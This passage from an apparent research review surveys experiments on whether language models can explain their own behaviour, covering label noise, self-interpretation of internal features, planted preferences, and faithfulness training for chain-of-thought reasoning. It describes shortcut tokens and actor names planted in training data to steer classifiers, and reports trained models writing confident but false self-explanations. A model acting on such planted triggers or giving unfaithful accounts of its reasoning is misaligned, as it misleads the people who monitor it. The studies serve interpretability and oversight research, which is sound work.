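Guo, Ruis and colleagues studied such labels in *Introspective Coupling*, mainly with Qwen3-8B. They used the removal recipe, with a cue such as "Hint: A" as the part of the prompt to be removed. All the labels come from the starting model, $M_0$, and stay fixed. A penalty keeps the trained model's ordinary answers close to those of $M_0$, so training minimizes

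$$\mathcal{L}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,e)}\big[-\log p_M(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the usual loss on the explanation $e$, given a question $q$ about the cue. The second term measures how much the model's probabilities for its answer $y$ to an ordinary prompt $x$ differ from the starting model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The main experiments used $\lambda = 1$.

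Suppose the starting model answers A with the hint and B without it. The label is then that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model answers B in both cases, the correct explanation is that removing the hint would not change its answer, so the original label is wrong for the trained model.

Guo and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three tasks. In the first, the cue is a hint added to an exam question. In the second, the model judges whether the writer of a story from a Reddit forum behaved badly, and the cue is an instruction that presents the story as somebody's Reddit post. In the third, the model answers or refuses a request, and the cue describes the user's role, such as an assistant in a children's homework programme. Without training, Qwen explained only 14 to 18 percent of cases correctly, even with examples in the prompt.

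The penalty reduced the changes in behaviour but did not prevent them. On new texts where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the trained model's explanations fitted its new behaviour 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for the Reddit stories and 63 percent for refusals. For hints, 88 percent of all explanations were correct about the trained model and 78.5 percent about the starting model. If the other 21 percent of explanations on the hint texts that required different ones all fitted the old behaviour, these figures imply that the correct explanation had changed for about a sixth of the questions. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern for hints in four other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Qwen3-32B.

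Without the penalty, the explanations instead fitted the starting model better than the trained one. The model's behaviour also changed much more. By the end of training on hints, it gave its original answers both with and without the hint on about 54 percent of questions, compared with 86 percent with the penalty. Almost all the additional change was in its answers to questions with a hint.

A simpler explanation for the main result would be that training made the model's behaviour easier to predict. Guo and colleagues tested this by training a fresh copy of Qwen on explanations of the trained model's new behaviour. The copy was right about the trained model 78.5 percent of the time, well below the trained model's 88 percent on itself. The copy was also no better at explaining the trained model than the trained model had been at explaining the starting model, so the new behaviour was not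 easier to learn. This is a demanding comparison because the copy and the trained model started out identical.

### Shared computation

These results are what one would expect from self-simulation, because a change in the answer that the model simulates also changes its explanation.

Guo and colleagues looked for shared computation with activation patching. They took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint changed the model's answer to only one of the two. They copied activations from one question to the other, at one word and one layer at a time, and measured the effect as

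$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}} - \ell_{\text{target}}},$$

where $\ell$ is the model's raw score for an output. The value is 0 if copying has no effect and 1 if it fully reproduces the output for the question that supplied the activations. They measured this effect once on the model's answer and once on its explanation.

Across words and layers, the correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the untrained model. This is good evidence that training with the penalty led the model to use much of the same computation for answering and explaining.

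The evidence is weaker for the answer without the hint, which is the answer the explanation has to state. For that answer, the correlation appeared only when the researchers copied activations from a question where the hint mattered to one where it did not. Copying in the other direction changed the answer without a matching change in the explanation. This second test is noisier because the two prompts no longer share the words where the copying takes place. Guo and colleagues have no explanation for the asymmetry.

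In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues wrote nonsense science questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", and assigned each an arbitrary answer that could not be predicted from the question's text alone. They trained Qwen to give these answers while it learned to explain the effects of hints on real exam questions. Its training included no explanations for the nonsense questions, yet 90.5 percent of its explanations for them were correct. A model that had learned to explain hints but had not been trained on the nonsense questions did no better than chance at explaining this model's answers.

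On new nonsense questions, 79.8 percent of the explanations were correct. The model had no learned answers to these questions and usually followed the hint, so a fixed rule could predict most of the changes. But the model also had to state the nearly random answer it would give without the hint, which a fixed rule could not supply.

### When the effect appears

Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations follow the model's current behaviour when the labels stay similar enough to that behaviour throughout training. In support, the effect appeared once $\lambda$ reached about 0.005, when the penalty began to keep the model's behaviour near its original state. The conference abstract of *Introspective Coupling* states that the effect occurs "only when" this condition holds, but results in the full paper contradict the word "only".

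Raising the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, pushed its behaviour further from the labels. The explanations became less accurate for both the trained and the starting model, but their accuracy fell faster for the starting model. The advantage for current behaviour therefore grew, even though the shift away from the labels should have made it disappear.

The way researchers update the model also matters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights, and its rank determines how many. At ranks up to 80, explanations did not fit the trained model better than the starting one, even though behaviour had changed. They began to fit the trained model better at rank 96, and the difference grew up to rank 256, the highest tested. Similarity between labels and behaviour therefore cannot be the only condition.

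### Random errors in labels

Outdated labels were at least correct about an earlier version of the model. To test labels that were wrong from the start, Guo and colleagues rewrote the labels at every training step, so that a chosen share described the model's current behaviour and the rest were random wrong answers. When at least 70 percent of the labels were correct, the explanations fitted the current model better than the starting one. At 60 percent or less, their accuracy collapsed for both versions of the model.

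The advantage at 70 percent is unsurprising, because the correct labels described the current model. The threshold also depends on the learning rate, which was five times higher here than in the main experiments. Guo and colleagues raised the learning rate because even a large share of wrong labels did little harm at the usual rate.

The theory of label noise does not predict the collapse at 60 percent, because the correct reply was still the most common label. A likely reason is that large training steps let each batch of wrong labels change the model before later batches could cancel the errors.

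Random errors can also do real harm in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" on some online reviews. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent.

| Model | Clean labels | 20% swapped | 30% swapped | 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
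| Llama 2 7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

With 20 percent of the labels wrong, every model lost less than four points. With 40 percent wrong, they lost between 9 and 37 points, even though most labels were still correct. Llama 2's higher score at 30 percent suggests that some of the variation comes from chance differences between training runs. A model with only two possible labels can also tolerate fewer wrong ones, because every wrong label supports the same wrong answer.

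Language models can tolerate many more errors when wrong answers are scattered. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained GPT-2 on paragraphs about invented people and places by 100 simulated writers. Each writer knew only 20 percent of the facts and was independently wrong about the rest. GPT-2 was more than 80 percent accurate when it always gave its most likely answer, but only about as accurate as a single writer when it sampled answers according to their probabilities.

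An earlier paper, *Transcendence* (2024), proves that a model can also outperform a single source in this way if that source makes random errors. But Abreu and colleagues point out that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, in which case a majority vote may not help. An attribution tool that regularly prefers punctuation or the first word is more like such a group than like 100 independent writers.

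### Labels from another model

Guo and colleagues also tested systematic errors by replacing Qwen's labels with labels that described Llama 3.1 8B, while the penalty kept Qwen close to its original behaviour. The correct explanation was the same for both models on only 53 percent of the examples. When all the labels described Llama, 69 percent of Qwen's explanations were correct about Qwen, compared with 88 percent when it trained on its own labels. At every mixture of the two sets of labels, the explanations fitted the trained Qwen better than they fitted either original model.

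Qwen learned to explain itself with 69 percent accuracy from labels that were right about its original behaviour only 53 percent of the time. This is the clearest case in these experiments of explanations being more accurate than their labels. But the wrong labels still lowered its accuracy by 19 points.

Llama's labels are only a partial substitute for those of a biased attribution tool, because Qwen cannot easily predict the pattern in Llama's answers. In Li and colleagues' hint experiment, Qwen explained Llama much less accurately than it explained itself, so many of the differences between the two models may have acted like random errors in Qwen's training. By contrast, if a tool names the determiner before the decisive noun instead of the noun itself, any language model can predict that error from the text.

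The labels in *Introspective Coupling* also record the effect of removing a single cue. This is easier for a model to simulate than comparing many words, as a top-word label requires. The experiments are good evidence that a model can correct labels about single cues, but they did not test whether it can correct attribution scores.

Direct comparisons suggest that predictable errors are harder to overcome than random ones. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes a transformer that learned arithmetic partly from its own answers to longer problems. In a further round of training, it still performed well when up to 80 percent of the labels were random, but it did worse when trained on its own answers than on randomly corrupted labels of similar accuracy. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a similar finding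 for BERT, which withstood random label errors but did much worse with realistic errors that depended on the text.

### Descriptions of internal features

Some models have also scored higher than the labels they were trained on at describing the internal features of language models. To find these features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at any one word. Another language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a label such as "city names", but these labels often contain mistakes.

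Li and colleagues trained models to produce such labels from a feature's direction, inserted into the prompt as if it were a word. They scored each description with another model, the simulator, which reads the description and predicts where in a text the feature will be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100. The table gives results for features of Llama 3.1 8B that were not in the training data, and for full activations, which combine many features.

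| Source of the description | New features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain itself | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained to explain the 8B model | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain the 8B model | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Reference labels | 43.3 | none |

The trained 8B model scored 1.8 points higher than the reference labels, a small difference given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 points. The 70B model did just as well, so a model does not need access to its own computation to match or beat the labels on this measure. But it does need to read the feature directions. Li and colleagues had fitted a map from the 8B model's activations to the 70B model's, and when training began from a random map instead, the 70B model scored only 39.5. On full activations, the 8B model did much better than either of the others, but there were no reference labels to compare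 it with.

Li and colleagues attribute the explanations' improvement over their labels to errors in the labels. They examined 100 descriptions that a language model judge had given the lowest score for similarity to the reference label. They attributed 43.5 percent of these cases to poor labels, about 27 percent to the trained model's mistakes, and the rest to rare features and errors by the judge. For example, one feature responded to phrases like "rather than". Its label described technical terms about computation, but the trained model correctly described phrases that express a contrast.

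### A larger gain with a smaller trained part

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, found larger gains without changing the language model at all. They trained only an adapter, a small function that converts a feature's direction $h$ before it enters the prompt. The simplest version is

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b,$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ a fixed vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 4,097 adjustable numbers. The model then completes a sentence that begins with "The meaning of" and the inserted vector.

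To score a description, Pepper and colleagues asked the model to write short conversations that matched it, and counted how many activated the feature. In one example, 51 features shared the original label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", and only 2 percent of the conversations written for it activated the feature. The adapter helped produce the description "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and all of the conversations written for that one activated the feature. They chose this example because it was striking, so the averages below are more informative. The figures are percentages of conversations that activated the feature, for features not used in training.

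| Model | Original label | Label and five paraphrases | Best adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.0 | 60.4 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 | 56.1 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 38.9 |

The adapter produced six candidate descriptions per feature. Pepper and colleagues picked the best in a first test and scored it again in a second. Each feature had only one original label, so it is fairer to compare the adapter with the label and its paraphrases. This comparison reduces the adapter's gain over the labels on the 70B model from about 20 points to 9, and on Gemma the adapter had no advantage. Another test measured how well a description distinguishes texts that activate a feature from texts that do not. The adapter did better than the labels on the 70B model but only matched them on the 8B model.

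Pepper and colleagues compare the gain to fitting a line through noisy data, where the line can be closer to the truth than the individual points. Suppose ten features with similar directions all respond to code that handles events. Eight of their labels mention events, and the other two are wrong in unrelated ways. An adapter too simple to memorize each label will tend to mention events when describing all ten features, including the two with bad labels. Each feature needs only one label because the adapter averages across similar features.

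Ordinary linear regression shows how this depends on the size of the adapter. With $n$ labels, $p$ adjustable numbers, and random errors of variance $\sigma^2$, the fitted values have an average variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n}.$$

The simple adapter for the 8B model had 4,097 adjustable numbers and was trained on about 40,000 labels, which by the formula would remove roughly nine tenths of the error variance. This estimate is rough because the adapter's output passes through an entire language model. But on one set of features, an adapter with 16.8 million adjustable numbers fitted its training labels very closely and predicted new labels less well than much smaller adapters, which is consistent with the formula.

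Models fine-tuned on attribution labels have far more adjustable weights than these adapters, so they could memorize individual errors. Training for only one pass through the data, as Doi and colleagues did, limits this memorization. Having many weights also does not always prevent a model from averaging out errors. When Pepper and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B model itself with low-rank adaptation, 62.3 percent of conversations activated the feature, slightly more than with the adapter.

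Averaging removes only errors that differ from label to label. In a separate experiment, Pepper and colleagues rewrote all the training labels in capital letters. The resulting descriptions were almost as accurate, with 60.7 percent of conversations activating the feature, compared with 61.8 percent before the change. At the setting that gave the most accurate descriptions, 80 percent of them were in capitals. Capital letters are harmless, but a model can learn any other regularity in its labels the same way, including an attribution tool's tendency to select the wrong word in a phrase.

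## Which labels and tests could separate self-knowledge from imitation of the tool?

To tell whether a trained model's explanations reflect self-knowledge or only imitate the attribution tool, researchers need cases where they know the right answer without using the tool. They can get these by planting a preference or shortcut in a model, or by editing a prompt and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

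### Planted preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, knew the right answers because they had drawn the preference weights of their 100 invented people at random. One of these people is Macbeth, who buys flats. He has a weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, and he takes the option $o$ with the higher total

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i,$$

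where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, put on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and everything else is equal. A flat with values of 0.5 and 0.9 scores 40 − 36 = 4, and one with 0.4 and 0.2 scores 32 − 8 = 24, so Macbeth takes the smaller flat with the lower ceiling. The training data contained 50 such choices per person.

After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each made 5,000 new choices, from which the researchers estimated the weights the models were using. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. The models then reported their weights in separate sessions, without access to their choices. The researchers later fine-tuned the models again on correct reports for half of the people and tested them on the other half. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the estimated weights.

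| Weights | Model | Before training on reports | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Planted | GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Already present | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Already present | GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The last two rows cover 100 new people, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, for whom the researchers had planted no weights. Training on reports of planted weights also improved the models' reports for these people, so the models had learned more than how to recite the planted weights. But these rows are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the first two, because a model's idea of what Jean Valjean would like comes from general beliefs about people, and another model could probably predict much of it.

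The main objection is that the reports could be accurate without drawing on the decision itself. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices could create both a tendency to choose high ceilings and a separate stored fact that Macbeth values them, and the model could simply report the stored fact. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility and did not test for it. Researchers could do so by altering the activations that carry ceiling height while the model makes a choice, then asking it in the same session how much ceiling height had mattered. The report should change if it is based on the decision, but not if it is based on the stored fact.

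For many purposes a stored fact is good enough, but it can become outdated when the model's behaviour changes. Guo and colleagues' explanations of hints did change along with the model's behaviour. Either way, the models were not imitating an attribution tool, because no tool supplied the labels.

### Planted shortcuts in text

Researchers can check attribution labels in a similar way. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted made-up tokens into texts so that the tokens determined the correct label. In the simplest version, one token always means "negative" and another always means "positive". In a harder version, both tokens appear and their order determines the label.

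They then checked that the models relied on these tokens. Models trained with the shortcut correctly classified at least 99.7 percent of new texts containing it. Models trained on the original data got 50 percent on the same texts, no better than guessing, so nothing else in the texts indicated the correct label. The next table shows the percentage of planted tokens that each tool ranked at the very top for short sentences from film reviews.

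| Tool | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients, ignoring signs | 99 | 100 | 95 | 51 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 29 | 31 | 100 | 83 |
| Integrated Gradients, special-token reference | 71 | 71 | 100 | 71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 98 | 77 | 100 | 85 |

Bastings and colleagues tested attribution tools on BERT with a single planted token. A label naming the tool's top-ranked word would have been wrong in 2 percent of sentences with LIME and 71 percent with Integrated Gradients using a zero reference. Changing only the reference reduced the Integrated Gradients error to 29 percent. The researchers ran each experiment once and did not test erasure, but anyone who trains on attribution labels could repeat the check on their own model and tool.

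The made-up tokens are less useful than ordinary names for testing a trained explainer. They look like nothing else in a film review, so a model could learn to name odd symbols without knowing anything about itself. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, on film reviews in which one actor's name always came with a positive label and another's with a negative one. The names appeared in only about 0.3 percent of the training reviews. Even so, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84 to 54 percent when the researchers inserted the name paired with negative labels, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70 to 33 percent when they inserted the name paired with positive labels.

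They had picked the actors arbitrarily, so nobody can tell from the text of a review which name affects the model's output. They also traced much of the effect to the first layer and a few components in later layers. Copying only the activations on this route from a review with the "bad" actor into one with a random name reproduced more than half of the accuracy loss. Planting names therefore lets researchers know something about the model's computation as well as its behaviour.

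A model may also ignore a planted feature if the rest of the input is informative enough. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) addresses this by changing some of the labels too, so that the original features predict them less well and the model has to use the planted one.

A more serious worry is that planted factors may be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's activations. All three had helped uncover planted behaviours in earlier work, but none helped Claude Opus 4.8 predict which edits to a prompt would change a model's natural behaviour. The researchers suggest that planted behaviours stand out because they often show up as concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt itself. Planted factors could be easier for a model to report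 for the same reason.

### Labels from measured behaviour

Researchers can also get labels by changing a prompt and running the model again, which doesn't require planting anything in the model. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and answers that Jordan wanted to help. If the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit. If the answer changes in this way, the added word counts as influential, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

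For hints such as a teacher's opinion, supervised training raised the correlation between predicted and actual influence from 0.04 to 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.03 to 0.61 for Qwen3 8B. After training, the models failed to mention these influences when they explained their answers freely, as they had with inserted words, so free explanations alone can understate a model's self-knowledge.

In the reinforcement learning version, half of the insertions have no influence, so a model that mentions every one earns only half of the possible reward and gets a correlation of zero. This training did teach disclosure, but the size of the effect for hints is uncertain. The paper reports the same correlations, 0.664 and 0.607, for reinforcement learning as for supervised training, which may be a copying error. Also, according to the methods section, the test compares explanations with the trained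 model's current decisions, but according to the limitations section, it uses decisions collected before training. If the limitations section is correct, the scores would show how well the trained model describes the decisions it made before training.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They add a cue to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and let the model reason and answer. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and predicts what the answer would have been without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then raises the probability of the successful reasoning and lowers that of the misleading reasoning.

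Their main score combines two rates. Recall is the share of influential cues that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of cues without influence that it correctly dismisses:

$$G = \sqrt{\text{recall}\times\text{specificity}}.$$

Reasoning that always attributes the answer to the cue has a specificity of zero, so $G$ is also zero. Training raised $G$ for gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On sentence pairs, recall rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. A simulator that saw only the answers did about as well as it had before training, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

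The benefit was much smaller for kinds of cue not used in training. For Qwen3 235B, $G$ rose from 34 to 72 percent with cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53 to 57 percent with cues that argued against one. Hase and Potts also trained models on varied follow-up questions, written by a language model, instead of cues. This improved the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points, but on two of the four datasets the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, and its reasoning was no more helpful than before. Neither kind of training helped with the other kind of test. These models seem to have learned to disclose particular kinds of influence, which is useful for monitoring them but is not a general ability to explain themselves.

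Karvonen and colleagues' training data cover a much wider range of causes. Another model, the investigator, picks out the target's unexpected behaviours and tests 5 to 15 edits for each. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it shifts how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift is at most 15 points. The labels come from the target's responses after each edit, so a weak investigator may choose uninteresting edits without making the labels wrong.

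In one version, Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, so it could not have merely learned from a stronger model's investigations. After training, it was much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change its answer, even though the training had not targeted hints. Qwen3-8B showed the same transfer with Claude Opus as the investigator.

This is broader transfer than Hase and Potts found, but the hint test does not require self-knowledge. When the hint had no effect, it matched the answer the model would have given anyway, so on exam questions a predictor who knows the subject can use the correct answer to guess whether the hint mattered. If the model followed a hint to a wrong answer, the hint probably caused that answer. If it followed a hint to the right answer, it probably would have answered the same way without the hint. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on these models,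 predicted the hint's effect on them about as well as they predicted it themselves.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write full explanations. The labels were the investigator's own conclusions, which may be partly wrong. The larger model improved from 59 to 68 percent at saying whether a hint had determined its answer, but the smaller one did not improve. On other behaviours, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations often contained confident, specific claims that were false. Asking a model about one stated edit currently works better than asking it why it did something.

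### Every edit asks a particular question

Measured labels avoid the quirks of attribution tools, but they still depend on what the researchers chose to change. In Karvonen and colleagues' programming example, Gemma's mistake almost disappeared when they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", but persisted when they used "upper" and "lower". Whether the parameter names caused the mistake therefore depends on which replacement names they are compared with.

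Each kind of intervention makes an assumption of this sort:

- Inserting a word treats the text without that word as the normal case.
- Removing a hint detects only hints that the model needed.
- Replacing part of a prompt measures the difference between two particular versions of it.
- Planting preferences as Plunkett and colleagues did assumes that a weighted sum describes how the model chooses.

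Cut-offs also matter. Karvonen and colleagues' yes-or-no questions exclude edits that shift a behaviour by 15 to 50 points, so a model trained on those questions never has to judge a moderate influence.

The assumptions behind a label based on a specific edit do less harm than those behind a top-word label because researchers can state them in the question. Anyone can check the answer to "Would your answer change if max and min were called a and b?", whereas the answer to "Which word was most important?" depends on the tool. Researchers can also test the model on edits it wasn't trained on. If it has learned how parameter names affect its answers, it should be able to predict what happens with "upper" and "lower" after training only on "a" and "b".

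### Can an observer predict the model better?

Another kind of test doesn't depend on how researchers produced the labels. It measures simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps an observer predict what the model does on related inputs. A faithful explanation should improve those predictions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) divides simulatability into generality, which is how far the explanation lets an observer draw conclusions about other inputs, and precision, which is how often those conclusions are right. An explanation can fail on generality by being vague or on precision by being specific but false.

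Mayne and colleagues' score, Normalized Simulatability Gain, measures how much of the possible improvement in an observer's accuracy an explanation delivers. An explanation that raises accuracy from 80 to 84 percent delivers 4 of the possible 20 points, a gain of 20 percent. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from areas such as medicine, business and ethics. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. The observers were five other language models. Every model's explanations helped them, with gains ranging from 11 to 37 percent.

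Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of steering it into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered the car into the men. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining errors. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect observer could have gained about 78 percent, but observers gained only 36 percent from its explanations.

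One-word explanations do badly on this kind of test. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three models answer questions about encyclopedia passages. They turned an attribution tool's output into sentences such as "The most important tokens for the model's prediction are ...". GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

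| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Model's own explanation, written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning, written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The comparison puts single-word labels at a disadvantage, because the word that decided the answer to one question is often irrelevant to the next. These labels might be more useful to an observer who had to predict the effect of small edits to a post. Still, even a perfectly accurate top-word label may be of very little help to users in predicting what a model will do next.

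A high score also does not prove self-knowledge, because an explanation can help predict a model's answers by revealing facts about the task. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the reasoning states that the passage does not mention the office that the second question asks about. To check how much of the benefit was specific to each model, they used one model's reasoning to predict another's answers. Llama 3 8B's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other models' answers, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama. Only the remainder could be evidence of self-knowledge, as in Mayne and colleagues' similar comparison.

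### A proposed experiment

The following experiment is a proposal, not a published study. It combines planted names with labels from several sources, so that self-knowledge and imitation of a tool would lead to different explanations.

Researchers would start with two models of similar size, such as Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They would fine-tune each model so that 100 randomly chosen actors' names each push its answer toward either positive or negative, while another 100 names, equally common in the reviews, have no effect. They would select the names separately for each model. To confirm that the fine-tuning worked, they would replace names in new reviews and check whether the answers change.

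They would then set aside half of the names of each kind and keep them out of all explanation training. No label could then teach a model which of these names matter. Four copies of Qwen would learn to name the most important word in the same reviews, using labels from different sources:

1. erasure applied to Qwen
2. LIME applied to Qwen
3. erasure applied to a copy of Qwen with random weights
4. erasure applied to Llama

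A penalty like the one Guo and colleagues used would keep the copies' classifications close to the original model's. Llama would also train on the first set of labels to check that a different model cannot guess Qwen's set-aside names.

On new reviews, the researchers would measure how often each copy's word matches Qwen's erasure label and how often it matches Qwen's LIME label. For the set-aside names, they would compute

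$$s = P(\text{names the actor} \mid \text{name matters}) - P(\text{names the actor} \mid \text{name has no effect}).$$

A copy that always names the actor scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that never names the actor also scores 0. To score well above zero, a copy must distinguish the names that affect Qwen's output from those that don't.

The most informative reviews would contain two actors whose names push the answer the same way, with either name enough on its own. Erasure will often pick an unrelated word in these reviews, as with "awful" and "terrible", even though replacing both names changes the answer. LIME hides many words at once, so it should pick an actor more often. The training data should include similar reviews with other names, so that a copy trained on erasure labels can learn erasure's mistake. With 300 such test reviews in each group, the standard error of each of the two rates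 in $s$ would be at most about 3 percentage points.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Each copy matches its own tool better than the other tool, and $s$ is near zero | The copies learned the tools' habits |
| The copies trained on erasure of Qwen and of its randomized version match Qwen's erasure labels equally well, and $s$ is near zero for both | The copies learned which words the labels usually name |
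| The copy trained on Qwen's erasure labels has a high $s$ for reviews with one actor, but not for reviews with two | The copy can predict how erasing a word would affect it, including where that is a poor guide to what mattered |
| The same copy also has a high $s$ for reviews with two actors | The copy knows which names matter to it and can correct the tool's mistake |
| All four copies have a similarly high $s$ | The labels taught the copies how to reply, and the knowledge was already in Qwen |

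If $s$ is near zero for every copy, Qwen may lack self-knowledge, or it may be unable to compare all the words in a review before giving a one-word reply. To find out which, the researchers could ask each copy whether replacing the actor's name would change its answer. A correct reply would mean the one-word format is the obstacle.

A high $s$ would leave open whether the model reads its own computation or recalls a stored fact about an actor, as with Macbeth's ceilings. Planted factors may also be unusually easy to report, so the same copies should be tested on predicting the effects of edits to ordinary reviews, which have no planted factors. Swapping the roles of Qwen and Llama and repeating the training several times would show whether the pattern depends on one model or a single training run.
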